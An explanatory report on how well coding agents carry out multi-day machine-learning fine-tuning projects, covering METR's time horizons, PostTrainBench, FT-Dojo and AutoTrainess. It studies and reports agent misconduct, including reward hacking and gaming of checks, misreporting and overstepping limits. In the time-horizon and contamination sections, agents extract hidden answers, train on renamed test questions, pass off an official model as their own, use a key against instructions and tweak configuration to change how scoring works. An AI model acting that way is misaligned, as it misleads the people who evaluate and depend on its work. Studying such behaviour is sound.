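# How well coding agents carry out multi-day machine-learning projects with little human direction

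## What a multi-day machine-learning project involves and how autonomy is measured

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing code, running commands on a computer and using the results to continue. At first, programmers gave these agents small jobs, such as fixing a single bug. By 2026 researchers were also giving them machine-learning projects that last for days, in which the agent trains or modifies another model, tests it and tries to improve the result. Much of the research inside AI companies consists of such projects, so how much of this work agents can do affects how fast AI develops. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

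The hard part is measuring how much human direction an agent received. An agent that ran for three days may have done three days of work, or an afternoon's work with long waits, and a person may have stepped in twice to keep it from failing.

### An example project

Suppose a small team wants to raise an open base model's score on a mathematics test. A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text and has not yet been made into an assistant. Anyone may download and modify an open model. This one is small, with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it solves 22% of the test's 500 problems. The team gives a coding agent eight graphics processors and a three-day weekend to raise the score. The figures are invented, but the job is common in the field.

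Someone first has to specify the goal. "Get the score as high as possible" leaves open questions such as whether the agent may use solutions written by a stronger model, or whether the small model may get worse at everything else. It also does not rule out reward hacking, which is raising the measured score in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, training the model on the 500 test answers would push the score towards 100% but teach it very little mathematics.

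Next the agent gathers training data, say fifty thousand problems with worked solutions. Test questions often appear in larger collections on the web, so the agent has to find and remove them. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers remain in the training data, and it inflates the score.

The agent then writes the code to fine-tune the model, which means training an existing model further on chosen data or rewards. Post-training is the stage of a model's development that consists of such training. The agent could train the model to imitate the worked solutions, or it could use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the problems itself and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

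The agent mostly waits while a job runs. One training run may take ten hours, during which it can crash, run out of memory or continue without the model learning anything. The code therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in its training. The agent can resume from the last checkpoint after a crash and compare the checkpoints at the end.

A checkpoint's score depends partly on chance. On 500 problems, a model whose true success rate is 40% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points because of which problems are on the test, so a checkpoint at 41% and another at 39% may be equally good. Changing the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, also shifts the result somewhat. If an agent scores twenty checkpoints on the test and reports the best one, that score partly reflects luck. The usual remedy is a held-out test set,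 which the agent uses only for the final measurement and never for training or choosing between versions. It picks among checkpoints with a different set of questions.

Suppose the first run reaches 38%. The agent then has to decide whether to try more data, cleaner data, longer training or the other method next. Each run takes ten hours, so about seven fit in the weekend, and a badly chosen one uses up about a seventh of that time. At the end, the agent reports what it tried, what it measured and what did not work.

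Most of this is a verifiable task, one whose success a program can score. If the team had asked why the model is so bad at geometry and whether that is worth fixing, the task would have been open-ended, and the agent would also have had to decide what to try and what would count as an answer.

### How a coding agent works

The language model inside a coding agent takes in text (and sometimes images) and produces text, so it cannot start a training run by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory, instructions and rules for continuing. The scaffold sends the model the team's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a tool call, such as a command that starts the training script. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. This repeats, often hundreds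 of times, until the model produces a final answer or the agent reaches a limit on time or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

During a ten-hour training run, the model may do nothing, and the agent can notice a crash partway through only if the scaffold calls the model again before the run is due to end. Scores therefore measure the model and scaffold together. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes spurious failures, before running the real test.

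A model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is limited, and the logs of a few training runs can fill it. Scaffolds commonly handle this through compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary so that work can continue. In its announcement of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can drop details of why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In the example project, a summary might omit why the agent gave up on a dataset on Friday night. OpenAI's solution, introduced as an experimental option in its coding tool Codex, lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, including old tool outputs missing from the notes.

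An agent can also give parts of the work to other agents, called subagents, which each have their own context window. One might clean the data while another writes the scoring script. The main agent usually gets back only a short summary of what each did, which saves space in its context window but means it may never see a subagent's mistake.

### Six phases of AI research work

The example covers only part of what AI researchers do. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a fuller list of more than sixty tasks at AI companies, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The list is modeled on O*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The table shows the categories as OpenAI summarizes them, with the matching parts of the example.

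| Phase | What it covers | In the example project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing mathematics as the target; dropping a method that has stalled |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a fair comparison of two datasets |
| Build | Code and datasets | Collecting problems, removing test questions, writing the training script |
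| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Starting the job, watching it, restarting it after a crash |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Judging whether 41% really beats 39% |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing the report |

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective, but they are useful for describing multi-day projects, where much of the disagreement is over whether a given agent is at 3, 4 or 5.

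Agents' work is spread unevenly over the phases. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by this scheme and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. The example project is also fairly simple compared with the work of a large laboratory. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success.

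### Three measures of length

People measure the length of an agent's work in three ways, which are often confused in headlines. The first is the time a skilled person would need, which measures how much work the task contains. The second is the number of hours the agent runs, including every wait for a job to finish. The third is the time between interventions, which measures how long the agent went without help. An intervention is a message or action by which a person corrects, redirects or unblocks the agent during its work. An unassisted success is a task the agent completes with no interventions.

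Suppose the agent starts work on the weekend's first training run at six on Friday evening. It writes the script in 15 minutes, launches a 30-hour job, and checks the log now and then. At noon on Saturday, a team member notices that the scoring script marks correct fractions as wrong and tells the agent to fix it. The agent scores the result early on Sunday. A skilled researcher would have needed perhaps four hours of actual work for the same task, but the running time would still have been more than 30 hours. The agent went 18 hours before the first intervention, and because of that intervention the run does not count as an unassisted success.

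The following week the agent rewrites the team's slow data-loading code in three hours, without help. The same researcher would have needed two full days. This second job runs for a tenth as long as the first, but would take a person four times as much work.

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and look fewer things up. Subagents further complicate measurements of working time, since four of them working in parallel for five hours add up to twenty agent-hours. OpenAI reports that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August 2026. This figure measures machine effort, and it could rise because agents got better or because researchers started more of them.

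Time between interventions comes closest to what people usually mean by autonomy, but it is not a direct measure of labor saved. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main researchers on its time-horizon work points out that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes a person longer.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do, METR's 50% time horizon, is based on human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR warns against reading it as the number of hours an agent can work alone.

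To get it, METR collects self-contained tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with automatic scoring. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. The agent then gets six runs at each task. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which one can write as

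$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ the predicted chance of success, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. The same curve yields the 80% horizon, which comes to $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only 3.

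The difference between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters a good deal for long projects. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because the chance of success falls sharply when a project chains several such tasks together. Three in a row would all succeed one time in eight, compared with about one time in two at 80%. This calculation assumes that failures are random, which is only partly true. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Retrying helps only with the inconsistent third.

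METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many workers could do them in parallel. By that rule, forty training runs that differ only in one setting would be a short task done forty times, but they would be one long task if each run depended on the results of the previous one.

Estimates of horizons longer than a few hours have become very uncertain. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half requires tasks that the model fails, and the tests have been running out of them. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra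 (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally because there are few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people in METR's original study had to stop after eight hours, so the lengths of longer tasks had to be estimated. By May 2026, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a time-horizon estimate can depend on the treatment of cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them left no data for several of the most informative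 long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from under two working days to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and quoting only the 71 hours leaves out that it depends on how cheating is treated.

METR has since moved to longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite also includes more open-ended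 work.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. Equal proportional increases in the horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5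 hours.

### Four kinds of evidence

Scored benchmarks, such as METR's suite, give every model the same task and the same scoring program. They are useful for comparing models and tracking change over time, but less informative about projects that nobody has prepared beforehand. Models are trained extensively on automatically gradable tasks, so a benchmark made of such tasks is likely to overstate their ability, according to the January note for METR. Discussing attempts to speed up the training of a small GPT-2 model, METR (2026) adds that the useful ideas may already be in the agent's training data, that the record includes the ideas that worked but omits the failures, and that tricks for a small model may not work on a large one. All of these doubts would apply to a high score on the example project.

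Experts who grade open-ended projects can catch what a scoring program misses, such as a comparison that was unfair from the start. They also tend to grade more harshly. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Such grading is slow and expensive, so the samples stay small, and the results depend partly on the graders' tastes. Work that fails an employer's standard could also be anything from useless to nearly acceptable.

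Companies' records of their own agents cover a large amount of real work and can show when people intervened. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours without intervention. This seems very far below a horizon of a work week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons in benchmarks and company records differ by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures from Epoch's capabilities index, though, so the exact factors deserve little weight. Part of the gap must also come from differences in what is counted, since researchers' requests may be vague or even impossible, and a task that needs a single correction no longer counts as an unassisted success.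 The records also have weaknesses. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and the company chooses what to publish.

First-hand reports from people who gave an agent a project and watched it work are the best source on how things go wrong, including what the agent misunderstood, how long it took anyone to notice, and what the correction was. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people write up the striking cases and rarely run the same project twice. They are more convincing when numbers support them. For example, colleagues at OpenAI say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, with one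 team ending its office hours altogether.

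## Fine-tuning a model from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents almost the same job as the example project. Each agent gets a small base model and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor to raise the model's score on one test as far as it can.

Four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) are each paired with seven tests, which makes 28 jobs. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, AIME 2025 of competition mathematics, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. HumanEval involves writing short Python functions, and BFCL tests function calling, where the model must turn a request into a correctly formed call to a software tool. The other two, creative writing from ArenaHard and medical conversations from HealthBench, have no single correct answer, so another language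 model grades them.

The agent gets internet access and a script that scores a model on the test, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. Its instructions forbid training on test questions, changing the scoring script and starting from any model other than the one provided. They also tell it never to ask the user for feedback, so nobody can correct a mistake partway through. Afterwards, a second AI agent checks the code for violations. If it finds one, the first agent gets the score of the untrained base model.

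Rank and colleagues compare the results with the official instruct models, which are the post-trained versions that the developers of the four base models released themselves. The official models also determine how much each test counts. After averaging an agent's results on test $i$ over the four base models, the benchmark gives that test the weight

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{1/(s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}})}{\sum_j 1/(s_j^{\text{instruct}} - s_j^{\text{base}})}$$

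where $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ are the average scores of the official and the base models. AIME, on which official post-training gained only 27.5 points, therefore weighs three times as much as function calling, on which it gained 83.5. With these weights, catching up with the official models on any one test is worth the same, about 6.2 points of the overall score.

The score covers 28 different jobs, each of which requires a model to be good at only one thing, although Epoch AI, which tracks the benchmark, describes it as a measure of broad post-training competence. The official models have to chat, reason, write code, handle several languages and behave safely, which gives the agents an advantage in the comparison. The official models' developers had the advantage of expert teams and typically thousands of processor-hours.

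### How close the agents came

In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2%, a little over a third of the way from the base models' score to that of the official ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%. The table gives the leading agents' overall scores and their scores on five of the seven tests, in percent.

| | Overall | Function calling | GSM8K | GPQA | AIME | HumanEval |
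|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official instruct models | 51.1 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 36.2 | 29.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 | 62.8 | 45.5 | 18.5 | 3.9 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 52.5 | 55.9 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 20.2 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 28.0 | 0.6 | 27.3 |
| Base models, examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 45.0 | 22.6 | 5.1 | 31.5 |
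| Base models, no examples | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 12.8 |

Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. A base model can often produce the right answer but writes it in a form the scoring script can't parse, which is why the base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Opus 4.6 raised them to 25.5%, about the level of guessing, which added 3.8 points to its overall score. Gains on the function-calling test added another 5.6, so the two tests account for 9.4 of the 15.7 points it gained.

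A few worked examples in the prompt raise the base models' score to 18.1% without any training. The six tests other than function calling contribute 18.0 points to that score, compared with 17.5 points to Opus 4.6's. Rank and colleagues expected simple supervised training to get agents to around 30%. They thought approaching 50% would probably take distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model), reinforcement learning or new methods.

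Agents beat the official models in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. These are real successes at optimizing for one skill. Rank and colleagues also highlight a score of 33% against 31% on GPQA, but that difference is too small to mean much on a test of 448 questions.

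Scores have risen since March. In the later version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, the best agent scores 27.9%. According to the PostTrainBench website's changelog, Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on April 24, and GPT-5.5 joined the leaderboard five days later. The newest scores come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper that reports separate results for several base models. The table below shows one set of these results. The paper's caption names the base model as Qwen3-4B, but the baseline scores are those of SmolLM3-3B.

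| SmolLM3-3B, trained by | Overall | Function calling | GSM8K | GPQA | AIME | HumanEval | Writing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer (official) | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 70.1 | 49.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 30.5 | 15.0 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 27.7 | 16.7 | 29.0 | 37.2 | 32.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 34.9 |
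| GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 33.2 | 5.0 | 46.3 | 8.0 | 20.9 |

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 raised the same base model's score from 4.5% to 24.0%. That closed about half the gap to the official version, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four fifths. Sol's training improved more than the model's formatting. With examples in the prompt, the SmolLM3-3B base model solves 52.9% of GSM8K and 32.4% of HumanEval, and Sol's fine-tuned versions solve 75.0% and 56.1%.

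Two things make the exact order of the agents less informative. First, Kimi K3's model got zero on function calling, the same as the base model. If it had matched Sol's 93.5% there, its overall score would have been 37.3% and it would have come first. Second, Sol cheated unusually often in METR's evaluation, and contamination is particularly easy on function calling, for a reason explained below. Sol's other scores are still far above those of the agents from March. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so even these figures are for an older generation of models.

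### How the agents used their ten hours

In one of the jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. It first scored the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a filter to remove examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test. Then it started a training run of two passes over 203,178 examples. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, with 38% of the training done.

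The agent now had just under four hours left. It cut the data to 20,000 examples. The trained model would not load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file and measured a score of 28.7%. A final run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

Most of this work is sound, including the filter and the recovery. The major mistake was launching a job that needed almost 15 hours when fewer than 10 remained. Timing the first few hundred steps would have revealed the problem and saved more than half the budget.

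**Data.** Agents mostly looked for public datasets that resembled the test, such as a different set of Python exercises for HumanEval. Sometimes they wrote examples themselves, as when Opus 4.5 invented patients' questions and suitable answers for the medical test. Agents put most of their effort into the data and the training settings. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight or more versions of its training script per job, while GPT-5.3 Codex wrote one or two.

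**Training method.** Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always after supervised training. They used GRPO, in which the model being trained answers each question several times and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in 33% of its jobs and Opus 4.6 in 3%. In one job, one agent tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

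Starting with supervised training makes sense when the base model can't yet format an answer, since reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce. Stopping there may have lowered scores on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Sonnet 4.6, which used reinforcement learning the most, had the highest HumanEval score of all the agents in March, 42.4%. That result comes from a single set of runs, though, and its overall score was an unremarkable 16.4%.

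Reinforcement learning is also harder to build, especially for training a model that itself acts as an agent. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which the coding agent starts from a minimal framework and has to build such a training system. The model being trained issues commands in a sandbox, sees the results and continues until a program checks whether it solved the problem. Episodes are long, and the same processors have to both generate them and update the model, so the number of updates that fit into the budget depends largely on how the coding agent divides the processors. There are 655 training tasks and 73 validation tasks, and half of the objective is the model's success on 100 software problems that the coding agent never sees. Supervised fine-tuning needs none of this machinery, which may be part of why agents prefer it when they have ten hours.

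Many agents stopped long before the time limit. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex at medium effort took 53 minutes on average. More time would probably have helped some agents. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving when its limit rose to ten hours, although Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours. Among agents with the same scaffold, those that worked longer scored higher. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

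The website has since added entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped early. These messages count as interventions under the definition used here, although they contain no advice about the work and a scaffold could send them automatically.

**Choosing a checkpoint.** The scoring script runs the actual test, and agents may use it as often as they like. They are instructed to submit their best model, so they pick checkpoints by test score. This somewhat inflates the final scores, especially on AIME, which has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. The team in the example project kept a held-out test set to avoid this problem. The agents are hardly to blame, since the rules allow them to choose checkpoints this way.

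The scaffold also made a large difference for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The lower score was practically the same as the base models'. Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and in Anthropic's Claude Code. The weakest models had more basic failures. For example, many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without a valid model to submit.

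### Contamination and other rule-breaking

All the agents showed that they understood the rule against training on test data, and they followed it in most jobs. Rank and colleagues still found 23 cases of contamination across five agents when they audited a newer group.

Opus 4.6 had 12 substantive cases of rule-breaking in 84 jobs, eight of them on HumanEval. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, but left the logic and test cases unchanged. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. It also used function-calling test data. Kimi K2.5 broke the rules on four different tests. In one job, after several failed attempts at fine-tuning, it submitted the official Qwen3-1.7B model as its own work and admitted this in the script. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive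 case and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Some contamination looks more like carelessness. The function-calling dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a section named "train" that contains the test questions. Rank and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 Codex Max separately from the 23 cases and found that it often trained on this section without recognizing the problem, and did so with three of the four base models. A careful researcher would have compared the section with the test first.

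Rank and colleagues' data give little support to their suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more. They base it on the best agent, Opus 4.6, having the most violations, but Opus did three times as many jobs as Kimi K2.5, which had violations on four tests in 28 jobs and so broke the rules at least as often per job. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no violations. More capable agents do seem to use subtler methods, as the renamed functions show.

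Other violations did not involve test data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI key for the scoring script and instructions to use it for nothing else. Two and a half hours into a creative-writing job, it noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. Around hour seven, after several training runs that produced garbled text, it used the key to generate training data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro trained a model with the wrong chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), then changed the model's configuration to make the scoring script switch templates. It mentioned this in its final message. In March the benchmark's maintainers re-ran five agents' jobs because of edits to the chat template.

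A flagged job is given the base model's score, so cheating lowers an agent's average whenever the judge detects it. This probably lowered Opus 4.6's HumanEval average, which was 24.7%, since the judge flagged eight of its 12 jobs on that test. The judge is a language model and may miss cheating or flag jobs that involved none.

### Raw data and specialized tasks

Much practical fine-tuning starts from whatever data a company already has. *FT-Dojo* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this situation with 13 tasks in five domains: mathematics, patent examination, chemistry, finance and questions about tables. The agent gets a shared pool of raw data and has to work out which parts are useful. In the mathematics data, for example, 82% of the problems have no solution.

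Agents start with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, so they can't gain many points from formatting alone. They have 12 hours on an Nvidia B200 and may use only supervised training, with at most 2,000 examples. They choose between versions using a validation set, and the final score comes from separate test questions, which makes the design stricter than PostTrainBench's.

Li and colleagues compared OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent to which they gave ready-made training tools, with their own FT-Agent, which runs on GPT-5.2 and has the same tools. FT-Agent also has three practices built into its scaffold. It plans each round from short summaries of earlier rounds instead of full logs. Before any full training run, it checks the code, tries the data on a small sample and monitors a brief run for problems. Afterwards, it reviews the scores, the training curves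 and a sample of wrong answers to decide what to change.

FT-Agent had the best result on 10 of the 13 tasks. It averaged 8.8 rounds per task, compared with 3.7 for OpenHands, and 24% of its rounds improved the result, compared with 17% for OpenHands. On one task, FT-Agent completed seven rounds in ten hours, while OpenHands took 410 steps within a single round. OpenHands left the model worse than it was at the start on several tasks, including two of the four tasks involving tables.

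Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. FT-Agent was the only method to score above zero on AIME, but its 13.3% was two correct answers out of 15. Li and colleagues also report that FT-Agent beat human experts with at least five years' experience. Those experts could clean data only with fixed rules, while FT-Agent could use GPT-5 to clean data and write new examples. The experts made the model worse on seven of the 13 tasks, including molecule editing, where its score fell from 22% to zero, so their results are a poor guide to what a good team would achieve.

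FT-Agent corrected its own mistakes in a run on molecule editing. Its first attempt damaged the model's vocabulary, and validation accuracy fell to 2%. The agent then repaired the data format, used a chemistry program to throw out impossible molecules, trained the model for longer, and matched the mix of editing operations to the task. Accuracy rose to 56%. The agent could make these corrections because each round had a specific fault that it could find by looking at the outputs.

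On a patent task, the model had to find the paragraph that justifies rejecting a claim. It was overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely, but the agent never identified this. The agent tried one general-purpose technique after another, including adding random noise during training, which lowered accuracy by 11 points. Accuracy fell to 8% at one point, and after seven rounds it was no higher than at the start.

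### Giving agents a researcher's routine

FT-Agent's scaffold combines planning, checks and analysis, so it is hard to tell which of them agents need most. AutoTrainess makes this easier to examine. Yu and colleagues wrote down how experienced people run a post-training project and turned this into tools and rules for existing coding agents, covering planning, data, training, evaluation and logging.

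The data tools make the agent read the scoring script and the chat template before it chooses a format, and then check the finished examples for duplicates, corrupted text and leaked test questions. For training, the agent must stay with one established software package and do a small trial run before a large run. After each evaluation, it receives 15 random examples with the model's answers and must decide whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the template. The log records what the agent tried in each round, why, with which settings, and what to do next.

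Yu and colleagues ran PostTrainBench with and without these tools, on an H20, a different Nvidia processor from the original H100.

| Agent | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 |

The 3.7-point gain for GPT-5.4 in Codex would not be convincing by itself. Rank and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points between repeated runs of GPT-5.4, and their average for the model was 3 points below the 23.21 that Yu and colleagues measured without the tools. But scores rose in all three pairs, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons on individual base models. In the other two comparisons, GPT-5.4 was training Gemma, and scores fell by about a point.

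Removing one group of tools at a time shows which failures each group prevents. Without the data tools, the share of training commands that failed rose from 7.2% to 12.7%, because badly formatted examples reached the training stage. Without the evaluation tools, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. It rose almost as much, to 19.6%, without the logging and planning tools, because the agent lost track of which model to evaluate and which fixes had already worked. The agent also completed fewer rounds without the logging and planning tools, and 30 models reached evaluation, compared with 111 with the full set.

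The effects on the score are harder to interpret. When GPT-5.4 trained Qwen3-4B, the score was 32.6% with the full set of tools, 26.7% with none, and 20.2% with only the training tools removed. That last score may be the lowest because the other tools rely on the training tools, for instance if they need the trained model to be in a particular folder. Evaluation failures did increase in this condition. Chance may also have had a large effect, since each score is based on only seven jobs.

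Very little in these tools is advanced machine learning. GPT-5.4 could almost certainly recommend reading the scoring script first, trying a small run before a big one and writing down what happened, but it seems not to have done these things consistently over ten hours. This gap between knowing and doing was wider for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tools helped it twice as much as they helped GPT-5.4, but it still scored lower with them than GPT-5.4 did without them. A routine can therefore make up for some of the difference between a weaker and a stronger model. Even with the tools, the best agent scored little more than half of the official models' 51.1%, so most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as the limited computing time or the choice of methods.

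Yu and colleagues also had a language model label what GPT-5.4 did in each round. In the first two hours it mainly matched its prompts and data to the test's format. It then moved on to writing new examples and, towards the end, to fixing the remaining errors. Using data that closely resembled the test improved the result in 8 of 26 rounds, and changing the template did so in 7 of 31. Preference training such as DPO helped in 1 of 35, and cautious further training at a lower learning rate or for fewer steps helped in 5 of 119. These rates partly reflect timing, because early changes start from a low score and are more likely to help. The agent continued from its best checkpoint 322 times and started over from the base model 133 times. Continuing from a checkpoint saves hours when time is short but carries forward any flaw in it.

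Some of what these tools do resembles what the contamination rules prohibit. Rank and colleagues count it as contamination when an agent studies which test questions its model got wrong and writes training data to address those failures, as Opus 4.6 did on function calling. After each round, AutoTrainess shows the agent the test examples its model failed and has it plan the next round around them. On the medical test, its late gains came from new training examples aimed at weaknesses that evaluation had exposed. This is normal practice with a validation set, but when it is done with the test set, some of the improvement may not carry over to new questions, and there is no way to tell from the scores how much.

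*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems from other groups that add their own structure. One of them, DataMaster, arranges different attempts at building a dataset in a tree and keeps a shared record of useful evidence. RSI-Dojo instead produces many post-training tasks that an agent can run, and uses records of agents working on them to train the agent's model. If that works well, a scaffold would no longer have to supply the routine.

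### An agent for everyday use

Hugging Face has released ml-intern, a fine-tuning agent that anyone can use. According to the summary *HuggingFace ml-intern* (2026), it reads papers and follows their citations, finds datasets and checks their quality, writes synthetic examples where data is scarce, launches training jobs, and retrains until the scores improve. In the launch demonstration in April 2026, it ran 12 supervised training experiments and raised Qwen3-1.7B's GPQA score from 10% to 32% in under ten hours, passing 27.5% after a little more than three.

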